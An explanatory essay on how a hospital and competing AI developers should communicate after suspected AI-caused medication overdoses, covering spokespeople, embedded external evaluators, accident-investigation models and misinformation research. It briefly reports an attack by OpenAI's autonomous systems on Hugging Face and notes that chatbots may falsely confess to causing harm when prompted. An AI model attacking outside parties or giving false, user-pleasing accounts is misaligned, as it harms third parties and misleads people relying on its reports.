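In each case the hospital should say what kind of information it is keeping back, why, who has seen it and when it will reconsider:

> We are not naming the medicine because that could identify the patients. We have told the regulator and every hospital that uses the assistant. We have also found a type of request that can produce a wrong dose. We are not publishing it while company B works on a fix, because someone could misuse it. Outside investigators have a copy. We will review this decision on Friday. We cannot discuss whether any member of staff was at fault while the investigation continues. We will keep publishing anything patients need to know to stay safe.

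"We can't comment for legal reasons" doesn't do this, because it could cover anything from a patient's name to a fault that is still putting people at risk. The hospital also shouldn't hold back a precaution to protect a secret. It can ask pharmacists elsewhere to check B's doses by hand tonight, even if it can't explain why.

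## Choosing who speaks when developers compete

A pharmacist at another hospital who gets that request tonight can't see the evidence behind it, so she has to judge it by who sent it. If company A sent it, she may suspect A of trying to win B's customers. She has less reason to suspect the motives of a hospital that has just admitted to overdosing five of its own patients.

### WHO's coordination group

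WHO wants countries to decide in advance who will speak about vaccines. In the 2022 manual that contains the sample holding statement, WHO also advises health authorities to set up a coordination group that meets regularly even when nothing is wrong. It suggests members from the health and education ministries, the public health institute, the national regulator, professional bodies and civil society. Journalists can also be members. When a crisis starts, the group meets within hours, adds relevant experts, and circulates talking points so that everyone tells the press the same thing. WHO also says in *Stakeholder management* (2017) that these relationships have to exist long before a crisis.

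WHO wants spokespeople to be trained in advance and to have the trust of the particular audience already. Before each interview, they should find out what the journalist is after and who else will appear, and consider whether they are the right person to answer. For example, a hospital's chief executive is the right person to apologise, but someone else should probably explain how software reads a decimal point.

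WHO also suggests declining a panel discussion that would give evidence and baseless opinion equal time. That makes sense for vaccines and autism, but on the first day of an AI incident, nobody knows which side has the evidence. A hospital that refused to appear beside the nurse would also look afraid of her.

The suggested members don't include vaccine manufacturers, although the list is open-ended and so doesn't bar them. A ministry can often manage without manufacturers because the regulator has the trial data and can have batches tested, but a hospital needs A and B because they hold the records. The hospital could keep them out of the group that decides what to say, but require them to give that group evidence and let them correct factual errors before publication.

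A trusted messenger is a person or body that an audience already believes on the subject. To find one, WHO sorts people into three groups: those most affected by a crisis, those who influence them directly, such as nurses, religious leaders, teachers and relatives, and those who influence them indirectly, such as academics and politicians. In the hospital, the people most affected are patients due a dose. The ward pharmacist influences them directly and can also report back what they ask.

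WHO also advises officials not to attack people whom the public finds highly credible, even when officials disagree with them. A nurse whose post has 2 million views is one of those people.

### Do trusted messengers change what people do?

Messages from health professionals can change people's behaviour, though the effects are usually modest. Before Thanksgiving and Christmas in 2020, American doctors and nurses recorded short videos asking people to stay at home. In a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2021, Emily Breza and colleagues ran the videos as Facebook adverts and randomly varied how heavily they advertised in each county. The adverts reached about 12 million users at Thanksgiving and 23 million at Christmas. In the three days before each holiday, the distance people travelled was about one percentage point lower in the heavily targeted counties. The share who left home on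 the holiday itself did not measurably change. Recorded infections were 3.5% lower in the targeted postal districts than in the others.

That is a decent effect for a short video. But the researchers compared many adverts with few or none, so we can't tell from the trial whether doctors persuaded people better than other speakers would have.

Vojtěch Bartoš and colleagues tested a different approach in the Czech Republic, in a study that *Nature* published in 2022. They surveyed 9,650 doctors and found that 90% trusted the COVID-19 vaccines. In a sample of 2,101 members of the public, the most common guess was that only half of doctors did. The researchers told a random part of this sample the real figure and followed everyone in it for nine months. Vaccination was about four percentage points higher among those who were told, and the difference lasted.

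In a third experiment, Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues (2019) compared ways of choosing people to spread word of monthly vaccination camps in more than 500 villages in the Indian state of Haryana. In some villages they recruited people whom residents named as good at passing on news, and in others they picked messengers at random. About 22% more children were vaccinated in the villages where residents chose. In an earlier trial in Karnataka, such nominees had also spread news more widely than villagers of high social status. A hospital could copy this by asking people on each ward whom they go to for news, and they may name a ward clerk.

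All of these messengers were conveying settled views. The Czech result depended on a real consensus among doctors, and in the first days after the overdoses there is no consensus about the cause. Announcing that nine in ten pharmacists suspect the software would only publicise their guesses. But pharmacists could honestly agree that somebody should check each dose by hand, so they should deliver that message instead.

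Polls suggest that neither AI companies nor governments start with much public trust. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 59% of American adults had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. People in some other countries trust their governments more. Across 25 countries that Pew surveyed in 2025, a median of 55% trusted their own country to regulate AI, with national figures ranging from 22% in Greece to 89% in India. When Gallup asked Americans that year who should test AI systems for safety, 72% chose independent experts, far more than chose the government or the companies.

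None of these polls asked whom people would believe after an accident. People who distrust regulators in general may still believe a regulator who announces a recall. The polls are a reason to look for an outside speaker to explain the cause, but the hospital should ask its own patients whom they believe.

### What each party knows and wants

WHO's goal of restoring trust in vaccines suits a public authority speaking about a product with proven benefits. After an AI incident, the people who know the most about the product work for the developer that sells it.

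The dosing case has five main parties, including the software vendor that sold the hospital the assistant and decides which model gets each request:

| Party | What it may know on the first day | What it wants | What it can credibly say | Where to doubt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | Whether the requests reached its model, and how the model answered | To keep customers, and to gain B's | "We have sent the hospital our records of these requests." | Any opinion about B's model |
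| Company B | The same about its own model | To avoid the blame, or at least share it | "Our model answered these requests, and we have saved the answers." | "The doctor should have noticed." |
| Software vendor | Which model received each request, and what appeared on the screen | To keep the hospital as a customer and both developers as suppliers | "All three requests went to the same model." | Whether its own software changed the answer |
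| Hospital | Who was hurt, what dose they got and who approved it | To protect patients and avoid a lawsuit | How many patients it has found, and what patients should do now | Whether its own settings contributed |
| Regulator | Reports about the same product from elsewhere | To protect patients, and to avoid awkward questions about letting the product on the market | Whether other hospitals have reported similar errors | Whether its earlier approval was sound |

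A biased speaker's statements can still be useful evidence, and those that hurt the speaker are usually stronger evidence than those that help. Suppose developer B would deny responsibility 80% of the time if its model was at fault, and every time if it wasn't. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that B's model was at fault should then lower that estimate only to about 44% after hearing a denial, because 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 1) ≈ 0.44. An admission from B would be nearly conclusive, since an innocent company would hardly ever make one.

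With only two developers, a factual statement by one can amount to an accusation against the other. If A posts "None of the three requests reached our model", it publicly implies that B's model received them. A may be telling the truth and is entitled to defend itself, but it would be fairer for both developers to send their records to the hospital, which can check them against the vendor's and publish the two answers together. The hospital should set a short deadline so that the company with more to hide can't silence the other by stalling.

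Developers can leave a flattering impression without lying. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's private version was less firm. Its central estimate was a speedup just below 2, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, saw the private version and calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. Anthropic's public statement was defensible, but most readers would have pictured a number noticeably below 2.

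Governments also have conflicts of interest. The American military buys AI systems, and an armed force that depends on a model has a reason to play down the model's faults. Developers also don't like to offend such a customer. At a March 2026 OpenAI staff meeting, chief executive Sam Altman told employees who might object to particular military strikes, "You don't get to weigh in on that," according to a partial transcript reviewed by CNBC and quoted by Techdirt.

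The US government also promotes AI. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety. Health ministries promote vaccines too, and people who distrust them point this out. But a government that promotes AI may also hope to earn export income from it or use it to choose military targets, and a health ministry usually has no such interests in vaccines.

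### Candidates for a neutral voice

Somebody outside this circle could speak about the cause. The main candidates differ a great deal in what they can see and how soon they could say anything:

| Candidate | Access to evidence | Right to publish | Speed | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government AI institutes | Often test models by agreement with developers; no automatic access to hospital records | Can publish, but agreements may protect confidential details | Days or weeks if they already have the model | Not dependent on developers for money, but part of governments that buy and promote AI |
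| National regulators | Can often demand records about products they regulate | The law may restrict what they release during an investigation | Can warn within days; findings often take months | Legal powers of their own, but may have cleared the product |
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access | Anthropic has no veto but can require some redactions | Already on site, though a recent assessment drew on about 11 weeks of data | Takes no payment, but Anthropic grants the access |
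| Four assessors at OpenAI | Limited to an agreed scope | OpenAI can request redactions and delays | Announced pilots run from six weeks to four months | OpenAI grants the access; other ties vary by assessor |
| Ad hoc expert panel | Whatever the parties hand over | Whatever the members negotiate | Days, if the members and terms are ready | Depends on who picks and pays the members |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Mainly published research | Publishes its own reports | Yearly, so far too slow | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity |

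The UN panel, which the General Assembly created in August 2025, can report what research shows about AI errors in medicine, but it is not set up to investigate a recent incident on a hospital ward.

Government institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, are much better placed to test a model. When the US Commerce Department renamed the American institute in 2025 (it had been the AI Safety Institute), it also asked it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. That duty would put the institute in an awkward position if a foreign hospital blamed an American model. Even without that duty, an institute that reproduced the wrong dose would have shown only that the model can make the error, and it would still need the hospital's and the vendor's records to establish what the model did.

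An ad hoc panel can work quickly if the question is narrow, as a group of cryptographers showed when it assessed Anthropic's work on lattices in November 2026. The hospital's panel might consist of a pharmacologist, a software engineer and an expert on language models. The hospital should name them before an accident, because anyone it names afterwards will look handpicked.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

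The newest candidates are outside evaluators who work inside AI companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for them. Evaluators used to mostly test finished models shortly before release, but some of the worst failures of 2026 began much earlier in development. Apollo's example is an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on the AI company Hugging Face. Apollo wants to do this work itself, so it isn't a neutral judge of the need for it, but it is right that testing only the final product can't find such a failure.

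Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started receiving employee-like access. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the tools that Anthropic's own risk assessors use. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR may tell readers whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

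METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out three weeks later. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the report, which is much broader than the October categories, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. This doesn't prove that Anthropic broke its new terms, because the work had begun in August, before the October announcement. METR could still state its main conclusions and tell readers what kind of evidence was missing.

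A committee of the British House of Commons then asked about the redactions. On 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give it the unredacted report, saying that the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers. She accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". A hospital patient certainly won't see evidence that a parliamentary committee can't, so both have to rely on METR's word.

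*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. Gyges points out that METR discloses strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, but Chan and Huamani note that the companies give it access and tokens, the units in which they meter the use of a model.

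METR's record is better than that suggests, because it has criticized its host, Anthropic, even while agreeing with the company's conclusions about risk. In May 2026, METR (2026) said publicly that a risk report from Anthropic did not adequately support its conclusion, and that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

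Gyges's other objection is harder to answer. Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but those examiners have access by law, while METR has it only as long as Anthropic allows it.

OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. In September 2026 Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says outright that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its terms are unusually clear:

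- The pilot lasts six weeks from early December, and OpenAI must approve the staff who take part.
- Transluce can ask for more access and OpenAI decides, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.
- OpenAI covers computing costs and pays Transluce nothing.
- OpenAI sees the report first and can ask for the removal of non-public information.
- Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
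- A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full version, and Transluce can take disputes to it.

That last route may be useful. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that doubts how independently OpenAI's nonprofit oversees the company, quotes committee member Zico Kolter as saying that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and met no pushback.

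Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month pilot with a team of six. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes more of the pilot's terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

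This rule about employees matters most after an incident, when the most useful witness may be an engineer who saw a warning and told nobody outside the company. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that employees help evaluators find their blind spots, and that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to them. She also complained that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to staff it hasn't approved in advance, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

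Mowshowitz is pleased that OpenAI started the programme voluntarily, but says it doesn't meet Altman's promise. He thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. All four organisations may do valuable research, but "independent assessors work inside the company" is a much weaker reassurance than it sounds. A spokesperson shouldn't use it in a statement about an accident that none of the four has examined.

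Even with perfect terms, an evaluator inside B would see only B's evidence about the overdoses. Someone has to compare A's records, B's records, the vendor's routing and the patients' charts. METR has at least worked across competitors. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave it access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and apart from exceptions noted in the report, no redaction removed anything important to its conclusions. But all four companies volunteered, and METR was assessing a general risk. A company that expects a lawsuit over a particular death may share less.

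### Sharing evidence without sharing a microphone

Transport accident investigators offer a better model. The US National Transportation Safety Board lets manufacturers take part in an investigation because their engineers understand the product. In return, the manufacturers agree that only the Board will release information about the investigation.

The rule is unpopular with companies that want to defend themselves. In March 2018 a Tesla using its Autopilot system hit a motorway barrier in Mountain View, California, and the driver died. A week later Tesla announced that the car had not detected the driver's hands on the wheel in the six seconds before the crash. The Board removed Tesla from the investigation in April, though Tesla said it had chosen to leave. In 2020 the Board concluded that Autopilot had steered the car out of its lane, which Tesla's announcement had not mentioned, and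 that the driver had failed to react, probably because he was distracted by a game on his phone.

The hospital could write the same bargain into its contracts. A, B and the vendor would hand over records and lend engineers, and only the outside investigators would speak about the cause. The Board's Mountain View investigation took almost two years, so the investigators should also have to publish progress reports. The one exception would be that any company that discovers a danger must be free to warn its own customers immediately.

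Different people can then speak about different things. The ward pharmacist tells patients who is checking their doses. The medical director gives the number of people hurt, the regulator advises other hospitals, and the investigators explain the cause once they have found it. Nobody has to vouch for something they can't know, although this differs slightly from WHO's "one voice".

### The limits on joint statements

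A statement signed by both A and B would impress people, because rivals seldom agree in public (OpenAI and Anthropic did so over cryptography in December 2026). Competition law normally allows two companies to warn the public about a danger together. They risk breaking it if they use the drafting to exchange information about prices or release plans, agree to withdraw their products together, or promise not to compare safety records.

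In April 2025 the European Commission fined 15 carmakers and their trade association about €458 million for colluding over the recycling of old cars. Among other things, carmakers had agreed not to advertise how much of a car could be recycled. A and B would run a similar legal risk if they agreed not to publicize how often their models get doses wrong.

Lawyers can work out a safe procedure, but it takes more than an afternoon. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the American competition authorities promised to answer companies' questions about joint projects within seven days, which was quick for them but too slow for a first statement. The parties should have their lawyers approve a short template in advance, limited to the danger, the precaution and the time of the next update. Alternatively, each company can send its facts to the regulator separately and let the regulator publish them.

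Joint statements also have a drawback unrelated to the law. If A and B agree on their wording beforehand, the public loses the main benefit of having two rivals, which is that each has a motive to expose the other's mistakes. Two separate accounts that match are therefore stronger evidence than a joint statement.

When an incident happens, confidentiality clauses are the more likely obstacle. The vendor's contract may forbid the hospital to publish screenshots or test results. In 2020 American regulators barred makers of certified health record software from using contracts to stop customers discussing safety problems, but a separate dosing assistant might fall outside that rule. Before signing, the hospital should ask for a safety exception and the right to name the companies involved, since other customers couldn't tell from "one of our suppliers" whether they use the same product.

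### Full Fact's alternative

Full Fact's *Framework for Information Incidents* assumes that the people responding will have different employers and points of view. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has developed it since 2020 with internet companies, civil society groups and governments. Participants try to agree on how serious the situation is and then plan proportionate responses, but they needn't all give the same message.

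The framework has five levels. At Level 1, the usual misinformation is circulating and no extra action is needed. Participants monitor and prepare at Level 2, begin to respond at Level 3, and step up their efforts at Level 4. Level 5 calls for as much cooperation as possible, and Full Fact puts only the start of the COVID-19 pandemic there. To choose a level, participants look at how fast claims are spreading, whether mainstream news has repeated them, whether they have crossed into other languages, and whether they are changing people's behavior.

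Full Fact deliberately sets no numerical thresholds, because a number of shares that is large in Croatia would be small in Germany. Participants may still disagree about the level, but their disagreement will be about something specific. Ideally, a group drawn from several sectors sets the level. Respondents to Full Fact's 2021 consultation were clear that governments should not set it for everyone else, and some said that technology companies had not yet shown enough credibility to lead. The same objections would apply to letting either the regulator or company A run the response to an AI incident.

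Conspiracy theories about 5G phone networks show how the levels work. Full Fact rates them at Level 2 in Britain in April 2019. It was already pointing out then that official guidance did not address people's concerns, but the guidance did not improve. By early 2020 the theories had merged with rumours about the coronavirus and people were vandalising phone masts, which Full Fact rates at Level 3. Full Fact assigned these ratings itself, after the events, so they illustrate the scale but don't show that using it would have prevented the vandalism.

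To use the framework for a suspected AI-caused harm, participants should rate unverified claims, as WHO and UNICEF's risk matrix allows. Full Fact defines an information incident as a cluster of inaccurate or misleading claims, but nobody yet knows whether the nurse's claim is inaccurate. If the participants rated it as false, they would be siding with A or B without evidence.

With that change, the overdoses probably start at Level 3. National newspapers have repeated the nurse's claim, which is a Level 4 sign, but it hasn't spread to other languages, and the known effects on behaviour are 11 refused doses and two hospitals preparing to switch models. A, B, the hospital and the regulator could all accept that rating without conceding anything about the cause. Each would then have its own work to do that evening, and B's would include asking the two hospitals not to switch to its model yet.

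## Correcting false claims and checking whether the response worked

By the third day, the hospital knows from its records that B's model handled all five requests, so it can correct the nurse's claim that A's model was to blame. But she was right that patients received tenfold overdoses after staff used the assistant, and nobody knows yet whether B's model or the hospital's own software made the mistake. A press release headed "Misinformation about our dosing assistant" would fail to separate the false claim from the true one and from what is still unknown.

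### False, open, or true but unwelcome

The hospital should sort claims by what the evidence supports before it answers any of them:

| Status | Claim in circulation | What to do | What to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | "A's model caused the overdoses" | Say that it is wrong, and explain what the records show | Implying that A's model is safe in general |
| Open | "B's model gave the wrong dose" | Say what evidence would settle it, and when to expect that evidence | Calling it misinformation, or "unfounded" |
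| True but unwelcome | "The hospital had switched off the warning for very large doses" | Confirm it, and say what has changed | Attacking the motives of whoever raised it |

An open claim may still turn out to be true, so each one in the log needs a review date.

Accurate claims can also mislead. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025) describes a *Chicago Tribune* headline about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. The headline was technically true, but there was no evidence at the time that the vaccine had killed him. Facebook users shared the story more than any other in the first three months of 2021. The hospital could face the same problem with a headline such as "Patient dies after AI suggests dose." It should respond by adding that investigators have not established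 the cause, rather than by calling the headline false.

### How to debunk a claim

Debunking means correcting a false claim after people have heard it. *The Debunking Handbook 2020*, by a large group of misinformation researchers, recommends a simple order, which the hospital could follow like this:

1. Start with the fact. "Company B's model handled all five requests."
2. Mention the false claim once, and say that it is false. "Early posts blamed company A's model. That was wrong."
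3. Explain the mistake. "The assistant uses models from two companies, and the screen does not show staff which one answered."
4. Return to the fact, and add what is still unknown. "B's model handled the requests. We do not yet know whether it gave the wrong dose."

A correction's effect depends largely on its explanation. People build a causal story of an event, and according to *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?*, a review of the research, they often prefer a complete story that is wrong to a correct one that is incomplete. The hospital can replace A with B in the story but can't yet say what went wrong, so its correction will probably persuade fewer people on the third day than it would after the investigation. It still shouldn't invent a cause to complete the story.

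Timing matters because people tend to believe statements they have heard before, and van der Linden and colleagues report that the first few repetitions have the largest effect. They also find that "backfire effects", in which a correction strengthens the false belief, are fairly rare, so fear of backfire is a poor reason to stay silent about a false claim that is doing harm.

### How well corrections work

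Researchers disagree about whether correcting false scientific claims works. In the corrected version of their widely cited 2023 meta-analysis, Chan and Albarracín found an average effect of d = 0.11 across 75 studies, which is not statistically significant. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) replied in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* that this figure comes from pooling two different things.

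Suppose people's belief in a false claim starts at 30 out of 100, rises to 70 when they hear the claim, and falls to 50 after a correction. The correction lowered belief by 20 points but left it 20 points above where it started. The meta-analysis counted the reduction as positive and the remaining false belief as negative, so this study would average out at zero. Simmons (2025), in *[127] Meaningless Means #4* compares this to a dieter who wants to lose ten pounds and loses five. Averaging the five pounds lost with the five left to lose would wrongly suggest that the diet had no effect.

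In their reply to Butler and colleagues, Chan and Albarracin (2025) estimate the effect of corrections alone at d = 0.39 (95% CI 0.28 to 0.50). They say they never claimed that corrections do nothing, and that zero on their scale meant that as much false belief remained as was removed. They also suspect that researchers leave weak corrections unpublished, which would make 0.39 too high. Butler and colleagues are right about the practical question, since a press officer wants to know whether a correction is better than none. But some false belief remains after a correction, so the hospital should expect some people to go on blaming A.

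Simmons advises against quoting any of these averages because the studies behind them differ so much. That is good advice for anyone trying to predict the effect of a particular press release, but it is still fairly safe to say that corrections usually reduce belief in a false claim and seldom eliminate it.

Belief in conspiracy theories is harder to change. *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a meta-analysis by the psychologist Lukasz Stasielowicz, which found an average effect of only 0.16 across 56 samples. Checking specific dates, numbers and quotations and offering another explanation both worked better than general appeals to be sceptical. Many of the studies had a high risk of bias, and most measured beliefs only immediately after the debunking.

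There is some evidence that corrections last longer than that. In a study published in 2021, Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood tested fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. The fact-checks reduced false beliefs by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale, and most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later.

### Prebunking, and how quickly it fades

Prebunking tries to protect people from false claims before they encounter them. Communicators warn people that someone may try to mislead them, show them a weakened example, and explain what is wrong with it. A prebunk can target a single claim or a technique such as frightening language.

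Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, ran five experiments with 11,759 people to see how long the protection lasts. In one, participants read a text about the scientific consensus on climate change, and some later saw a misleading petition that disputed it. In another, they played a game in which they spread fake news themselves. The figures are effects in standard deviations, compared with people who received no prebunk:

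| Type of prebunk | Immediately | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Text, repeated once after about a week | Not measured | Not measured | 0.48 |
| Game | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | Not significant |

Short videos also remained effective for about a month. People's memory of the prebunk was a better predictor of how long it worked than their motivation was, which is a reason to keep it short and repeat it.

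Prebunking may also make people suspicious of everything. Suppose that before a prebunk, people accept 70% of true headlines and 40% of false ones, and that afterwards they accept 50% of true headlines and 22% of false ones. They believe fewer false headlines, which looks like success. Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell true from false from the general tendency to say "false". It measures the ability as:

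d′ = z(share of true items accepted) − z(share of false items accepted)

Here z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a normal curve. The score is 0.78 before the prebunk and 0.77 after it, so these people became more suspicious but no better at telling true headlines from false ones. If they had still accepted 70% of true headlines, the score would have risen to 1.30.

Two large analyses disagree about whether prebunking helps people tell misinformation from reliable information or makes them more suspicious of both. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that games and videos helped people tell the two apart without adding to general suspicion. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability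 and Criterion* combined 30 experiments with 30,530 people and found roughly the opposite. The second analysis covered a wider mix of methods, including media literacy training, which may explain part of the difference.

Prebunking a specific claim can also fail. In *Fighting fire with fire*, Biddlestone, Green and colleagues (2025) prebunked conspiracy theories about COVID-19 vaccines and climate change in two preregistered studies with about 1,800 people in total. It did not reduce belief in the theories. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, debunking reduced people's reliance on false AI-generated text, but a warning beforehand did not.

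On this evidence, the hospital should put more effort into correcting claims than into warning people about them in advance. It can't prebunk "B's model gave the wrong dose", because that may be true, but it can warn people about a weak kind of evidence, whichever company it implicates: "You may see screenshots in which a chatbot says it caused the overdoses. The chatbot has no access to our records, and it may apologise just because someone asked it to."

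### Changing beliefs without changing behaviour

Most of these experiments measured what people believed. Van der Linden and colleagues find that misinformation has very large effects on beliefs, much smaller effects on attitudes, and small effects on what people intend to do. Few studies measured behaviour. If false claims change behaviour much less than they change beliefs, the same may well be true of corrections. In *Combatting the persuasive effects of misinformation*, Van Huijstee, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026) criticise research on corrections for concentrating on whether people rate a claim as accurate and neglecting their attitudes and behaviour.

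In an American experiment published in 2015, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler corrected the myth that the flu vaccine gives people flu. Fewer people then believed the myth, but those most worried about side effects became less willing to get vaccinated. A later replication by Kathryn Haglin did not find that drop in willingness, so it may not be a general pattern.

A patient could believe the hospital's correction about A and B and still refuse insulin, because she wants to know whether her dose is right, not which company's model answered. She needs a pharmacist to check the dose against her chart and talk to her about it.

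### When the corrector has something to lose

Company A has a strong reason to publicise the correction, and its engineers understand the logs better than the hospital does. But expertise persuades people less when the expert has an interest in the answer. Susmann and Wegener (2022), in *The independent effects of source expertise and trustworthiness on retraction believability*, had 226 people read about a warehouse fire. An early report blamed flammable materials that a company had stored carelessly, and an investigator later said there was no evidence of such materials. Some participants read that the investigator had worked on hundreds of fires, and others that this was his first. Some also read that he owned shares in the company.

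People believed an experienced investigator more than a novice, but only if the investigator owned no shares. A second study with 353 students found the same pattern. A's technical expertise may therefore do little to persuade people when it says its own model didn't cause the harm, so the hospital or the outside investigators should publish the correction.

Companies do better by answering a false claim than keeping quiet. *Countering Corporate Misinformation*, a meta-analysis of 13 studies with 5,650 people, found that organisations' responses reduced belief in the claims against them by 0.24 standard deviations and improved attitudes and intentions towards the organisation by 0.19. However, it concludes that such responses are often not enough.

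Experimenters usually test corrections on claims they know to be false, but a company could use the same technique against a true claim. A clear, detailed rebuttal with a plausible alternative explanation might work well there too.

### Does the whole framework work?

An experiment can show that a correction changes beliefs without showing that a health authority does better by adopting WHO's full method of listening, rating, responding and tracking. Abuhaloob, Purnat and colleagues (2024) looked for evidence of that benefit in a systematic review, *Management of infodemics in outbreaks or health crises*. They found 945 records and included 29 studies, all about COVID-19 and published between 2021 and 2023. The studies differed too much to combine in a meta-analysis.

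The review says that most of the interventions were effective, but also that the quality of the evidence "was not robust". In its main text, it calls the quality "only moderate". The studies are a mixed bag:

- Italian medical students scored higher on digital health literacy after a course, rising from 2.9 to 4.2.
- A Spanish information hub reached a million users in March 2020, which is a measure of reach and not of benefit.
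- About a third of the studies tracked what people were searching for or posting.

Most of the studies in the review examined only misinformation, although WHO's method is also supposed to deal with questions and information voids. The review describes no comparison between authorities that used the whole framework and similar ones that did not. Tina Purnat, who co-wrote the review, also helped to write WHO's competency framework. That doesn't make the review wrong, and its assessment of the evidence is not favorable.

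WHO knew about this gap early on. *A Public Health Research Agenda for Managing Infodemics* (Calleja, AbdAllah and colleagues, 2021), which WHO drew up with 110 experts in 2020, lists the evaluation of interventions as one of five areas for research. Abuhaloob and colleagues add that health authorities have done much work that they never published, so the framework may work better than the literature suggests. For now, the case for using it in an AI incident rests on evidence for some of its parts and common sense about the rest, so it would be inaccurate to tell a hospital board that the framework is proven.

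### Objections to the idea of an infodemic

In *Infodemic*, Simon and Camargo (2024) object to the term "infodemic", which the political analyst David Rothkopf coined in 2003 during the SARS outbreak. They argue that an epidemic has one identifiable cause, whereas information comes from many sources with different aims. People also choose what to read, believe and share, rather than catching beliefs like a virus. Many posts reach a large audience by broadcast rather than by passing from person to person. Surveys during COVID-19 found that many people knew where to find reliable news, which casts doubt on the idea that the volume of information overwhelmed them.

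These are good criticisms. Simon and Camargo concede only that the word "infodemic" helped bring experts together. In WHO's defence, the practical steps don't depend on the metaphor, since a hospital can log and answer questions without thinking of rumours as an infection. But the metaphor may still affect what people do, because the natural response to an infection is to contain it. "Questions and rumours about the overdoses" is a better heading for the hospital's log than "infodemic".

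Other critics say that alarm about misinformation is out of proportion. Jennifer Allen and colleagues estimated in 2020 that fake news made up about 0.15% of Americans' daily media diet. Views and shares don't measure belief, so the 2 million views of the nurse's post don't mean that 2 million people were convinced A was to blame. Estimates also depend heavily on definitions. Abuhaloob and colleagues cite research that put health misinformation at between 0.2% and 28.8% of social media posts. *Misinformed about misinformation* (2024), a commentary on the field, calls the argument about the extent of the problem polarising.

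A small average can still hide a serious local problem. The most dangerous rumour in the hospital consisted of 40 messages on two wards, too few for any national estimate to detect. However, the critics' point is a reason not to treat every false post as an emergency, as is WHO and UNICEF's own risk matrix.

The most serious objection is that the label "misinformation" gives officials a licence to censor. *Ethical Considerations in Infodemic Management* lists censorship among the main ethical issues. The 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations made the objection more pressing, because the capacities that countries must develop now include "risk communication, including addressing misinformation and disinformation". The regulations define neither term and don't specify who decides what counts as either.

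The United States rejected the amendments to the International Health Regulations on 18 July 2025. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said they opened the door to "narrative management, propaganda, and censorship". He overstated what the amendments require. They don't order anyone to remove posts or give WHO the power to do so, and a country could comply by answering questions promptly. The regulations still require respect for human rights and fundamental freedoms. But "addressing" misinformation is a vague requirement, and a government that wanted to silence a doctor could cite it. The drafters could have limited that risk by specifying that countries should address misinformation by informing people.

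### The laboratory origin of COVID-19

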